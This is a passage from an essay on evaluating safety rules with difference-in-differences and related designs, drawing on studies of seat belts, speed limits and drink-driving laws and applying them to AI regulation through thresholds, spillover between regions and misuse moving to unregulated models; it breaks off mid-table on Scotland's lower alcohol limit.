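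Complete offsetting would require a very large change in driving. If a belt reduces the risk of dying in a crash by 40%, a driver would have to crash 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as often to face the same danger as before. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so their risk from that driver would rise by the full 67%. In Britain, where belt use rose by about 55 percentage points, complete offsetting by the new wearers would have raised pedestrian deaths by roughly 0.55 × 67% = 37%. The upper end of Broughton's interval is 15%. The 40% rise in cyclists killed by cars is about what complete offsetting would produce, but pedestrian deaths should then have risen by a similar amount.

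Robertson concluded that Peltzman's assumptions, model and data did not justify his findings, and that data Peltzman had left out showed that the standards reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting, but the direct benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it.

Winston and colleagues report that most tests of car safety policies have found that drivers offset at least some of the benefit by taking more risks, but they criticise those tests for relying on totals for whole cities, states or countries. Careful drivers are more likely to buy cars with new safety devices, so their good records can be mistaken for an effect of the device. Winston and colleagues instead followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock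 brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had given up the extra safety to make faster trips.

That inference goes too far. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so if drivers were taking more risks, collisions should have increased. The study found no significant increase. Its sample also contained only 16 accidents that caused an evident injury or worse, far too few to show that airbags failed to reduce injuries.

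The American belt laws give a rough idea of how large any offset could be. Belt use in most of the eight states rose from about 16% to 45%, and Wagenaar and colleagues say that wearing a belt reduces the risk of death by 30 to 50%. If the reduction is 30%, front-seat deaths should have fallen by 9%, close to the 8.7% they found. If it is 50%, deaths should have fallen by 16%, and drivers would have had to become about 8% more dangerous to explain the difference.

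Even that gap has other explanations. The drivers most likely to crash are the least likely to start wearing a belt, so a rise in belt use prevents fewer deaths than it would if all drivers were equally likely to start. *Reconsidering the effects of seat belt laws and their enforcement status* argues that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated how much the laws increased belt use.

A small offset would be very hard to detect among pedestrians. *Methodological issues in testing the hypothesis of risk compensation* (1997) points out that not everyone covered by a safety measure will necessarily change their behaviour. People who already wore seat belts had no new reason to drive differently. If the 29% of people who started wearing belts became 10% more dangerous, pedestrian casualties would rise by only about 3%.

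The evidence therefore counts strongly against complete offsetting from seat-belt laws. It is compatible with no offsetting or a partial offset, perhaps a few per cent more danger to other people. Peltzman later called his paper "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still thought every regulation provokes some offsetting, and said his critics disputed only its size.

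### Developers above and below a threshold

An evaluator could compare developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it. This works well when there are many similar developers on both sides of the threshold. A company with $510 million in revenue probably resembles one with $490 million, so if California's heavier duties reduce harm, the harm rate should fall more at the larger company than at the smaller one.

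The largest developers matter most, but they earn many times the $500 million threshold and serve far more people than any company below it, often with more capable models. Researchers could learn little about them from an estimate based on two medium-sized developers. Comparing the largest developers with much smaller ones requires parallel trends, which are unlikely when the large companies release different products to different users and their models improve at a different pace.

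Matching a rule's threshold to its purpose makes this comparison harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends such matching, for example by selecting developers according to how their models perform on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a legislature follows this advice, the rule will cover the developers of the most dangerous models, and evaluators will have no similar group of uncovered developers to compare them with.

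The smaller companies also face some regulation. California's revenue threshold only separates heavier duties from lighter ones, and the EU's rules may already apply to a developer that California's law does not cover at all, because the EU's computing threshold is lower.

Small companies often build their products on large developers' models, so a rule that covers only large developers can also reduce harm at small companies. Comparing the two groups then understates the rule's effect. Suppose that after a rule passes, the harm rate falls by 30% at large developers and by 10% at small companies, and that half of the small companies' decline comes from using the large developers' safer models. The comparison gives 0.70 ÷ 0.90 − 1, a 22% reduction. Without the spillover, the small companies' rate would have fallen by about 5%, and the estimate would be 26%. Companies near the threshold can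 also restructure or delay a training run to stay below it, so the evaluator should group companies by which side of the threshold they were on before the legislature proposed it.

### Products and harms outside the rule

Comparing products from the same company avoids some of these problems. The EU's high-risk duties will cover software that screens job applicants but generally not software that ranks sales leads. If one company sells both and builds them on the same model, a better model should improve both. The evaluator could measure how often each product ranks people wrongly and check whether the screening software improves more after the duties begin. But users may move to products outside the rule, and some of the harm may then occur there instead.

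The closest equivalent to comparing front and rear seats is comparing two harms from the same product. If a rule requires a chatbot to respond safely to users who mention self-harm, an evaluator could compare harm from those conversations with harm from wrong medical advice, which the rule does not cover. The users, the model and the growth in use would largely be the same. The two harms need to have risen and fallen together for some time before the rule. The evaluator should also choose the second harm in advance, because there are dozens to pick from and at least one will nearly always make the rule look good.

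The rule might still make the uncovered harm worse if the company moves safety staff from that harm to the covered one. Suppose incidents of the covered harm fall from 100 to 80 while incidents of the uncovered harm rise from 100 to 110. If growing use caused the rise, the covered harm would also have reached 110 without the rule, so the rule reduced it by 27%. If the loss of staff caused the rise, the rule prevented 20 incidents and created 10. To tell which happened, the evaluator could check records of where staff worked, or whether the uncovered harm also rose at companies outside the rule.

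Researchers have begun to use such comparisons to study AI laws. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tests whether state laws affect how much AI-generated content political candidates use. It compares candidates running while their state's law was in force with earlier candidates in that state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year, to see whether those under the law used less AI content. Its statistical model includes a separate baseline for each state and for each election year.

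The model counts candidates as regulated if their election was held after the law took effect. A candidate whose state's law began in September would count as regulated in a November election, even though much of the campaign came before the law. This would probably make an effective law look weaker than it is. The amount of AI content is also an intermediate measure, since a drop in that amount doesn't show that fewer voters were deceived.

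### A model in which weak rules reduce safety

Offsetting behaviour in AI could come from companies as well as users. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game between a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for an industry such as healthcare. The developer invests first, the specialist builds on the result, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.

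A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a weak rule can backfire. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in 20 in revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds.

| Minimum safety | Units the developer adds | Units the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
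| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 9 for the final product | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| 7 for the developer's model, 14 for the final product | 7 | 7 | 14 | 91 | 91 |

Without a rule, the developer adds 5 units because any unit it leaves out would be missing from the final product. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 9, the developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum, so final safety falls from 10 to 9.

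In the third case, each company has to add 7 units, which neither would have chosen to do alone. Both earn more than without a rule, because each gets half the revenue from the other's extra investment.

Laufer and colleagues prove that this kind of backfiring occurs for a broad class of cost functions. In their model, it happens only when the required safety level is no higher than the companies would have reached anyway, and never when the rule applies to the developer alone. They did not measure any company's response to a real law, and their model reduces safety to a single number that both companies and the regulator can observe.

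The theory predicts that after a weak rule for specialists, general-purpose models will be less safe before they are adapted, and specialists will do more safety work of their own. An evaluator could check this by running the same safety tests on the original models and the finished products, before and after the rule.

Backfiring would also distort a comparison between regulated and unregulated industries. If both use the same general-purpose model and its developer cuts back on safety, products in the unregulated industry will probably become less safe too. The regulated products would then look better by comparison, even if they were less safe than before the rule.

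## Comparing states that raised speed limits with states that did not

From 1974 to 1987, Congress capped speed limits on all American roads at 55 miles per hour (mph) to save oil. States that did not enforce the cap risked losing federal highway money. In April 1987, Congress let states raise the limit to as much as 65 mph on rural interstates, the main long-distance highways outside cities. Thirty-eight states did so within the year and two more in 1988. The rest, mostly in the Northeast, kept the old limit, so researchers could compare the two groups over the same years.

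Raising the speed limit relaxed a safety rule instead of introducing one, so a rise in deaths would be evidence that the old limit had been saving lives.

### Two versions of parallel trends

Written as a formula, the basic difference-in-differences estimate is:

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T is the harm rate in the places under the rule, C is the rate in the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. Suppose some states adopt a chatbot rule and others don't:

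| Harmful events per million conversations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the rule | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| States without it | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2. Parallel trends here means that the first group's rate would also have fallen by 1 without the rule, from 10 to 9. The two groups can start at different levels because the formula uses only the changes.

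In percentage terms, though, the comparison states' rate fell by 20%. If the states with the rule would have had the same percentage fall without it, their rate would have reached 8, and the effect is −1, half as large. The two versions of the assumption give the same effect only if both groups start at the same rate or the comparison group's rate doesn't change. *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) assumed equal changes in mph for driving speeds and equal proportional changes for crash rates. The choice matters for AI rules too, since harm rates probably differ a lot between markets.

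Researchers usually check whether crashes in the two groups of states followed similar trends before the change. Similar trends make it more believable that the groups would have stayed on the same path without the change, but something else could still affect one group just as the rule starts. Van Benthem's earlier draft, *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?* (2011), gives the example of a bad winter that hit the Midwest but not the Northeast. Crashes would rise mainly in states that had raised their limits, and the higher limits would wrongly appear to be the cause.

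### Deaths on the rural interstates

Baum, Lund and Wells (1989), in *The mortality consequences of raising the speed limit to 65 mph*, studied deaths on rural interstates and other rural roads. They compared the months of 1987 when the new limit applied with the same months of 1982 to 1986. In the states that raised the limit, they estimated that rural interstate deaths were 15% higher than they would have been at 55 mph (95% interval 6 to 24%). In the states that kept 55 mph, rural interstate deaths were 6% lower than expected, but the interval ran from 23% lower to 13% higher. These states had too few deaths to rule out a rise almost as large as the one estimated for the states that raised the limit.

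The estimated increase was larger in later years. *Motor vehicle crash fatalities in the second year* (Baum, Wells and Lund, 1990) put it at 26% for 1988, and the estimate for 1989 was 29% before any adjustment for how much people drove.

Garber and Graham (1990), in *The Effects of the New 65 Mile-per-Hour Speed Limit*, fitted a separate interrupted time series to monthly deaths in each of the 40 states from January 1976 to November 1988, adjusting for season, unemployment, seat-belt laws and a long-run trend. The median state had about 15% more deaths on rural interstates and 5% more on other rural roads. Results varied widely, and in some states deaths appeared to fall.

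The 5% figure matters if a study uses other rural roads as the comparison group. If people who get used to 65 mph also drive faster on those roads, the comparison roads become more dangerous too. Comparing a 15% rise with a 5% rise would then give 1.15 ÷ 1.05 − 1, or just under 10%, which understates the harm. Something similar may have happened in Michigan, where *Effects of the 65 MPH Speed Limit on Injury Morbidity and Mortality* reports that deaths also rose on freeways that stayed at 55 mph.

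### Deaths across the whole state

In *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, the economists Lave and Elias (1994) argued that all of these studies should have counted deaths on every road, not just those where the limit rose. States had to show that most drivers obeyed the 55 mph limit to keep their federal money, and the easiest way was to send patrols to the interstates. A national commission found that 29% of patrol hours went to rural interstates, which had only 9% of road deaths. A higher limit would free officers to catch drunk drivers or inspect trucks. It would also attract drivers from country roads to interstates, which are much safer per mile. Both changes could save lives on roads where the limit stayed the same.

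Lave and Elias therefore compared deaths per mile driven on all roads in each group of states.

| Change in deaths per mile, all roads | 1986 to 1987 | 1987 to 1988 | 1986 to 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that raised the limit | −4.68% | −1.55% | −6.15% |
| States that kept 55 mph | −0.07% | −2.55% | −2.62% |

The estimated effect of the higher limit over the two years is a fall of 3.6% (0.9385 ÷ 0.9738 − 1). Seat-belt use can't explain the difference, because it rose by about 27 percentage points in both groups.

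The timing counts against their explanation that moving police and traffic saved lives. The whole relative improvement came in 1987, when the new limit applied for only part of the year. Oregon, for example, did not raise its limit until December. In 1988, the first full year at 65 mph, the improvement should have grown, but the states that had raised the limit did slightly worse than the others.

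Lave and Elias also reran Garber and Graham's model with different outcomes and data up to 1990. The answer depended on what they counted:

| Outcome | Estimated change at 65 mph |
|---|---|
| Deaths on rural interstates (Garber and Graham) | +15% in the median state |
| Deaths on all roads (Lave and Elias) | No detectable change |
| Deaths per mile on all roads (Lave and Elias) | −3.4% on average |

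They estimated a single effect for the 40 states combined, a 5.1% fall in deaths per mile. This estimate uses only states that raised the limit, so a national improvement from mid-1987 would look like an effect of the limit. To check for this, they treated the ten other states as if those states had also raised their limits in June 1987. They found no general fall there, which counts against a national improvement.

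The results for single states suggest that the model's estimates included the effects of things other than the speed limit. The estimated effect of the new limit was a 24% fall in Arizona's death rate and a 17% rise in Iowa's, both statistically significant. If rural interstates had 9% of Iowa's deaths, as they did nationally, deaths on them would have had to nearly triple to produce the 17% rise on their own.

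The insurers' institute IIHS replied angrily to an earlier version by Lave. *Comments on "Did the 65 mph speed limit save 3,113 lives?"* (Zador and Lund, 1991) called the evidence that police had moved "scant" and the conclusions "nonsense". Lund and a colleague made a more useful objection, described in Farmer's (2019) review, *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*. Rural interstates account for so few of a state's deaths that a real increase there could go unnoticed in the total. A 15% rise on roads with 9% of the deaths adds only 1.35% to the state's toll. This could explain why total deaths showed no change, but not why deaths per mile fell.

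### New trips and diverted trips

A state's deaths per mile can fall even as its total deaths rise. Suppose a state's interstates have one death per 100 million miles and its other roads have three. The state raises the interstate speed limit, the interstate death rate goes up by a fifth, and interstate traffic grows by a quarter. The extra traffic could be new trips or trips people used to make on other roads.

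| | Before | After, if the trips are new | After, if the trips moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate miles (millions) | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Interstate deaths | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Other miles (millions) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Other deaths | 240 | 240 | 225 |
| All deaths | 260 | 270 | 255 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.55 |

The statewide rate of deaths per mile falls whether the trips are diverted or new, but the number of deaths falls only when they are diverted. New trips add ten deaths, and they lower the rate because they add so many miles on the safest roads.

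Lave and Elias had some evidence that drivers switched to rural interstates from other roads. In the states that raised the limit, traffic grew 1.73 times as fast on rural interstates as on all roads together. But traffic off the interstates also grew 1.36 times as fast in those states as in the states that kept 55 mph. If drivers had simply moved from country roads to interstates, traffic off the interstates should have grown more slowly. Lave and Elias also didn't show how fast interstate traffic had been growing before 1987, so part of the shift may be an older trend.

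Whether to divide deaths by miles driven depends on why people drove more. *The fatality consequences of the 65 mph speed limits, 1989* (Baum, Wells and Lund, 1991) found that the 29% increase in rural interstate deaths shrank to 19% after adjusting for more miles and more people per car. It attributed almost 400 of about 600 extra deaths to higher speeds and the other 200 to changes in mileage. Dividing by miles is right to exclude those 200 deaths if people would have driven the extra miles anyway, but it hides deaths the higher limit caused if people drove more because they could drive faster.

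An AI rule can create the same problem. If it leads people to trust chatbots more and start using them for harmless tasks such as finding recipes, harm per conversation will fall even if nobody is safer. Measuring riskier kinds of use separately would avoid this.

### Whether police and drivers really moved

Lave and Elias had little evidence that the police had changed what they did, and no count of patrol hours before and after the speed limit rose. Nevada had told federal officials that it had moved officers to other work, four more states implied the same, and an official of the police chiefs' association confirmed it in a private communication. Lave and Elias restated their argument in 1997. It depends on drivers and police having moved, and *A Reexamination of Resource Allocation Responses to the 65-MPH Speed Limit* (Greenstone, 2002) found no evidence that either had. It also found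 a sharp rise in death rates on rural interstates.

Other results are mixed. Houston (1999), in *Implications of the 65-mph speed limit for traffic safety*, used data from all 50 states for 1981 to 1995. Like Lave and Elias, he found that the higher limit was associated with lower death rates across all roads combined, although rates on rural interstates rose. Grabowski and Morrisey (2007) used data up to 2002, including the years after Congress abolished the national limit in 1995. They estimated that the abolition raised rural interstate deaths by 36 to 37% and found very little evidence that driving or deaths had fallen on other rural roads.

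Farmer estimated that each 5 mph increase in a state's maximum speed limit between 1993 and 2017 was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and freeways and a 2.8% higher rate on other roads. Lave and Elias would predict a lower rate on other roads, but many states raised limits on those roads too. Farmer's model also has no separate baseline for each state, so some of the association may exist because sparsely populated western states have always had both fast roads and high death rates.

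Van Benthem studied roads within Oregon and Washington rather than comparing distant states. He compared rural interstates with other major highways, where the limit stayed at 55 mph. Fatal crashes per mile on the rural interstates rose by 44% relative to those highways, and all crashes by 14%. When he used only the urban stretches of interstates as the comparison, the increase in fatal crashes was 62%.

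A 44% rise in fatal crashes on a small number of roads doesn't show whether the total rose. Oregon's rural interstates had 24 fatal crashes a year before the change, so a 44% rise would add about 11. The comparison highways had 156, so a 7% fall there would have cancelled the increase. The estimate is also a ratio of two changes, so it doesn't show which group of roads changed. It would still be 44% if fatal crashes had stayed constant on the interstates and fallen by 31%, or 48 a year, on the other highways. Van Benthem's 2011 draft supports the more pessimistic interpretation, that fatal crashes increased on the interstates, since the raw number rose most there.

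He also tested directly for diverted traffic and found little, but the test was weak. For Oregon, the only one of his three states with traffic data from 1987, the 95% interval includes shifts of more than 20% in either direction.

The higher speed limit very probably increased deaths on rural interstates. Lave and Elias were right that a fair assessment must count deaths on every road that drivers or police might move to, but the evidence that statewide deaths fell is weak. It relies on a fatality rate, which new trips can lower without reducing deaths, and on shifts in police and traffic that later researchers mostly failed to find.

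### Pollution and travel time

Counting deaths on every road would still miss harm to people who were not on the road. Van Benthem found that carbon monoxide pollution rose by 14 to 24% near the interstates with higher limits, and nitrogen oxides rose by 8 to 15%. In California, fetal deaths in the last three months of pregnancy rose by 9% in nearby areas. He estimated these increases by comparing places close to the affected roads with places further away.

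Higher limits saved drivers time, but a 10 mph increase in the limit raised actual speeds by only 3 to 4 mph. Van Benthem put a money value on the time saved, crashes, fuel and health, and found that the costs of the higher limit were two to seven times its benefits. Many drivers still gained, because other people bore much of the cost. The higher limit would have been worthwhile only if a life was valued at less than about $0.9 million to $2 million, far below the figures governments normally use.

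### Misuse that moves to other models

An AI safety rule may cause displacement, meaning that misuse moves from models the rule covers to models it doesn't. The misuse would most likely move to foreign models or to open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run and alter. A law may bind the developer of an open-weight model, but regulators can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

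Suppose a rule makes regulated models refuse to help with fraud. Some fraudsters give up and others switch, and nothing else changes.

| Frauds committed with AI help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated models | 1,000 | 600 |
| Other models | 200 | 500 |
| All models | 1,200 | 1,100 |

The rule prevented 100 frauds, or 8%. An evaluator who counts only frauds committed with regulated models will report a 40% fall, because that count treats displacement to other models as prevention. Using the other models as a comparison group overstates the effect even more, because each fraudster who switches lowers the count for regulated models and raises it for the comparison group. The estimate is then 0.6 ÷ 2.5 − 1, a fall of 76%.

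The evaluator therefore has to count harm involving models from every supplier. Company logs are little help because they don't show what people do with models on their own computers. Counting victims through bank records or police reports of all fraud would be better, although a real improvement may be too small to see in those totals. It would help to publish both the total and the figure for regulated models. If fraud involving regulated models fell sharply while the total showed no visible change, the cause could be either displacement to other models or a small true effect. A rise in frauds traced to other models would point to displacement.

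A fraudster who switches to a weaker model may commit as many frauds but steal less, so an evaluator should measure money lost as well as frauds committed.

Ordinary users can switch products too. Lave and Elias argued that the 55 mph limit affected the safest roads most and pushed drivers onto more dangerous ones. A rule that made the leading chatbots refuse most medical questions could similarly send people to products that give worse advice. Harm from the leading chatbots would fall, but total harm to patients might rise.

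### One model in many places

Users in Texas look like a natural comparison group for users in California, but they usually get the same model, so they also benefit if California's law makes it safer. Suppose the rule changes California's harm rate by E, and a share s of that change also reaches the comparison state. If the two states would otherwise have changed alike,

estimated effect = E − sE = (1 − s)E

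If the rule prevents two harmful events per million conversations in California and one in Texas, then s, the share of the effect that spills over to Texas, is 0.5, and the estimate is half the true effect. If the developer ships the same model to both states, s may be close to 1, in which case the estimate will be about zero however well the rule works.

The bias reverses if the rule makes the comparison state more dangerous. Misuse might move there, or the company might test its riskier features there instead of in California. Then s is negative, and if s is −0.25, the estimate is 25% too large. Both kinds of spillover can happen at once, so an evaluator can't assume that spillover always makes the estimate too small.

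California's law on frontier models is very hard to evaluate by comparing states, because it applies to developers and their models as a whole. A safety framework that governs how a company trains a model will affect every user of that model, including users in other states. If Californians were no safer than Texans after the law passed, that would be almost no evidence about whether it worked.

### When products differ by region

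Researchers can still compare places with and without a rule if companies change their products only where the rule requires it. Companies have done this, though mainly over data protection. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the Italian data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 did not grant people and companies based in the EU rights to the models that could interpret images.

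Even these differences were not complete. Italians could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Europeans could use products that others had built on the withheld Llama models. Such access makes the two regions more alike and the estimated effect too small. To correct for this, an evaluator could ask companies what share of users in each region received the safer version, and divide the estimate by the difference between the shares. If 90% of users in one region and 10% in the other have the safer version, an estimated fall of 1.6 events per million conversations implies a fall of 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2 among the users whose version depends on their region. This correction works only if the rule affects harm solely by changing which version people use.

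The comparison also works only if the version released outside the region is the one everyone would have received without the rule. If a company holds back a risky feature in Europe and launches it elsewhere as planned, the other regions show roughly what Europe avoided. They no longer show this if the company improves the feature everywhere while negotiating with European regulators, because the other regions then get the improved version too.

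The method works well for harms to users, such as dangerous medical advice, because the harm occurs where the user is. It works much less well for fraud and cyberattacks, because someone using an unrestricted model in one country can attack victims in another. Counting cases by where the victims live would then fail to show that one region's rules had made its users less dangerous. The evaluator would need to record where the attacker was, which investigators often don't know.

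## Comparing states that adopted drink-driving laws at different times

When states adopt the same law in different years, researchers get many before-and-after comparisons instead of one. A recession might explain why deaths fell after one state's law, but recessions don't begin in each state just as that state's law takes effect. American states adopted drink-driving laws at different times. Utah and Oregon set the legal limit for drivers' blood alcohol at 0.08% in 1983, when most states that had a limit used 0.10%, and every state had done the same by 2005.

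### The first evaluations of the 0.08% limit

In March 1998, President Clinton said that 600 fewer people would die each year if every state lowered its blood alcohol limit to 0.08%. The figure came from researchers at Boston University, who had compared the first five states to adopt the limit with five nearby states that kept 0.10%. The share of driver deaths involving alcohol fell 16% more in the states with the lower limit.

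Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check the evidence. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1999) found serious weaknesses in the Boston study. The researchers had not explained how they chose the comparison states, and they had paired a state that used random roadside checkpoints with one that prohibited them. The results favoured the law in only three of the five pairs. The national projection assumed, without giving a basis, that alcohol-related crashes would fall by up to 10% in all the other states.

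Staff at the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had studied the same five states using six measures of alcohol involvement in each. Nine of the 30 results were statistically significant falls, which is more than chance would usually produce, although the six measures overlap a good deal. NHTSA told the public that deadly crashes involving alcohol had fallen by 4 to 40% in four of the five states. The 40% came from a single measure in Vermont, where the number of fatal crashes varies a lot from year to year.

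Three larger studies came out in April 1999, and two of them disagreed about North Carolina. One, covering 11 states, found that deaths involving heavily drunk drivers had fallen relative to deaths involving sober drivers. The other, from the University of North Carolina, found no clear effect. Drunk-driving deaths had continued an existing decline, while deaths involving sober drivers had risen markedly. One of the researchers on the 11-state study argued that drunk-driving deaths would also have risen without the law, but the North Carolina team thought the law had not changed the existing trend. The answer depends on whether, without the law, drunk-driving deaths would have followed the same trend as deaths involving sober drivers.

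The third study covered all 50 states and found that the ratio of drinking to sober drivers in fatal crashes fell by 8% in states that adopted the 0.08% limit. GAO pointed out that a ratio can make the change look bigger. Between 1995 and 1997, the number of drinking drivers in fatal crashes nationwide fell by 6%, the number of sober drivers rose by 3%, and the ratio fell by 9%. If more traffic caused the rise among sober drivers, the 9% is the better figure, because the number of drinking drivers would otherwise have risen too. The study estimated that a nationwide 0.08% limit would save 590 lives a year, with a range from 200 to 958.

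GAO found strong indications that the lower limit saved lives in combination with other drink-driving laws, publicity and consistent enforcement, but no conclusive evidence that it reduced deaths by itself.

### Laws that arrive together

Three of the first five states also introduced administrative licence revocation within ten months of lowering the legal alcohol limit. Revocation lets officials suspend a driver's licence after a drink-driving arrest without waiting for a conviction. Comparing deaths in those states before and after that period can't show which law was responsible for any change.

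California lowered its drink-driving limit in 1990 and introduced licence revocation six months later. An early study found a 12% fall in alcohol-related deaths, but it had only one year of data after the limit changed. A better study by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles used four years of data. It linked licence revocation to 9 to 13% fewer fatal and serious crashes in which drivers had reportedly been drinking, and found no significant fall in those crashes from the lower limit. The study still concluded that the two laws had most likely worked together, since the limit had been in force on its own for only six months. NHTSA often quoted the 12% and rarely mentioned the later study.

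Data from many states can help separate the effects of two laws if some states have only one and some have only the other. For 48 states from 1980 to 2003, Freeman (2005), in *Drunk Driving Legislation and Traffic Fatalities*, counted 381 state-years with an alcohol limit but no licence revocation, and only 28 with licence revocation but no limit. Researchers can therefore estimate what revocation adds to a limit, but can say very little about what it would do alone. The counts also omit most of the changes legislatures made. By one account Freeman cites, California amended its drink-driving laws 55 times between 1980 and 1986.

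If two duties always start together, an evaluator can still estimate their combined effect. California's frontier AI law began requiring safety frameworks and incident reports on the same day, so an evaluator can't use its start date to tell which of them reduced harm.

### Dee's estimate and Freeman's reanalysis

The economist Thomas Dee tried to fix the weaknesses of the early studies by using all the states in the continental US at once. Dee (2001), in *Does setting limits save lives?*, concluded that the 0.08% laws were effective, and his preferred estimate was a 7.2% fall in all traffic deaths. Studies of this kind use an equation like this:

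Y_st = α_s + γ_t + βD_st + e_st

Y_st is the death rate in state s in year t, usually as a logarithm. The baseline α_s accounts for lasting differences between states, such as their roads, and γ_t accounts for changes that affect every state in the same year, such as safer cars. D_st is 1 when the law is in force and 0 otherwise, so β is the law's estimated effect. The full model also adjusts for variables such as unemployment and other traffic laws.

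Because of how Dee coded the two limits, the 7.2% estimate compares a 0.08% limit with no limit, but most legislatures were deciding whether to lower an existing 0.10% limit. Freeman separated the two steps over the same years and found that introducing a 0.10% limit was associated with 5.4% fewer deaths, and lowering it to 0.08% with a further 3.1%.

Freeman also found that Dee's method overstated how certain the result was. As with the monthly deaths in Connecticut, neighbouring observations were not independent. The part of a state's deaths that the model did not explain had a correlation of about 0.5 from one year to the next. The variable for a law switches on when the law takes effect and stays on, so a run of years with unusually few deaths that began for some other reason can look like strong evidence for the law.

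To allow for this, Freeman randomly shuffled the laws' dates among the states and ran the equation again, 10,000 times. Because the shuffled dates are fictitious, the spread of the estimated effects shows how large an effect can appear by chance.

| | Lowering the limit to 0.08%, 1982–1998 | Lowering the limit to 0.08%, 1980–2003 | Licence revocation, 1980–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in deaths | −3.1% | −2.2% | −6.1% |
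| Ordinary p-value | 0.062 | 0.079 | below 0.001 |
| p-value from shuffled laws | 0.336 | 0.701 | 0.004 |

In the longer data set, the fictitious laws appeared to reduce deaths by 1.1% on average, half the effect estimated for the real ones. Freeman suspected that the equation had not fully accounted for the general decline in deaths. The estimate for licence revocation was much more robust.

In the published version, Freeman (2007) reports no evidence that the 0.08% laws reduced deaths, but they may still have done so. The estimated effect was a 3.1% fall in deaths, with a p-value of 0.336. That implies a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a 9% fall to a 3% rise. Even with 48 states and 17 years of data, the method could not reliably detect a 3% fall, which would have meant more than a thousand fewer deaths a year when about 40,000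 people were dying annually on American roads.

### States that chose the law and states under federal pressure

States tend to adopt a safety law when people there are already worried about the problem, and worried people may change their behaviour without a law. Eighteen months before the limit changed in North Carolina, two measures of alcohol involvement there improved significantly relative to other states. Dee and Evans (2001), in *Behavioral Policies and Teen Traffic Safety*, attribute only 20% of the fall in deaths among 18- and 19-year-olds to seat-belt laws and higher drinking ages. They describe a long decline in teenage drink-driving that no particular state policy seems to explain. If the decline was faster in states that legislated early, the estimated effect of the laws in an equation like Dee's would include some of it, because γ_t removes only the changes that all states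 share.

Federal pressure gives researchers a way to test for this. In July 1984, Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that did not raise their minimum drinking age to 21 by October 1986. Some states had already done so by choice, while others sued or wrote their laws to expire if the threat was lifted. Miron and Tetelbaum (2007), in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, argued that adoption in the reluctant states depended less on local concern about drink-driving. They estimated the law's effect on the death rate of 18- to 20-year-olds for different groups of states:

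| States included | Estimated change in deaths | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 continental states | −11.7% | Yes |
| Adopted in 1983 or later | −7% | Yes |
| Adopted in 1984 or later | −4% | No |
| Adopted after 1984 | About 0 | No |
| All except the four earliest to return to 21 | −3.5% | No |

Most of the apparent benefit came from Michigan, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey, which all acted before the federal threat. Among the states that adopted by 1983, deaths were 16.7% lower in the year of adoption, but one to two years later the estimated reduction was only 5.4% and no longer statistically significant.

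This is good evidence that the average for all states misrepresents most of them, but weaker evidence that the drinking age has no effect. States that wanted the law may have enforced it better, in which case the law would have worked there and failed elsewhere. The model also produced some strange results. In the states that adopted after 1984, it estimated 10% more deaths one to two years after adoption. It also associated every drinking age above 18 with more deaths among 17-year-olds, who were too young to drink legally in any case. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that 17-year-olds had fewer chances to drink and drank more heavily when they did. The estimates may instead reflect changes unrelated to the drinking age.

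Dee and Evans raise the separate possibility that a higher drinking age may postpone deaths. If people learn to handle alcohol and driving partly through experience, a later start could move the dangerous period to their early twenties. Compared with a drinking age of 21, an age of 19 was associated with 5.2% more deaths among 18- and 19-year-olds, but people who had grown up under the lower age had 7.5% fewer deaths at 22 and 8.9% fewer at 23. The two effects roughly cancel out. The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant for a drinking age of 18, so the evidence is only suggestive.

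A 1998 Act provided $500 million in grants over six years to states that adopted and enforced the 0.08% limit, according to NHTSA. Congress later threatened to withhold highway money. Freeman's published article found no reduction in deaths either in states that adopted the limit before the federal pressure or in those that responded to it.

### Scotland's lower limit

Scotland provides a cleaner test of lowering the limit alone. On 5 December 2014, it reduced its limit from 0.08% to 0.05%, while England and Wales kept theirs at 0.08%. Scotland did not change its penalties or introduce random breath tests.

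In *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (*The Lancet*, 2018), Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues compared weekly road accidents from January 2013 to December 2016, using police records of about 35,000 accidents in Scotland and 527,000 in England and Wales. They measured traffic with about 300 automatic counters. They could not simply count accidents involving drivers over the limit, because the police form recorded only whether a driver was over it. Lowering the limit would therefore have added drivers to that category even if nobody drank more.

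| Ratio of accident rates, after to before | Scotland | England and Wales | Scotland relative to England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.07 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.13) |
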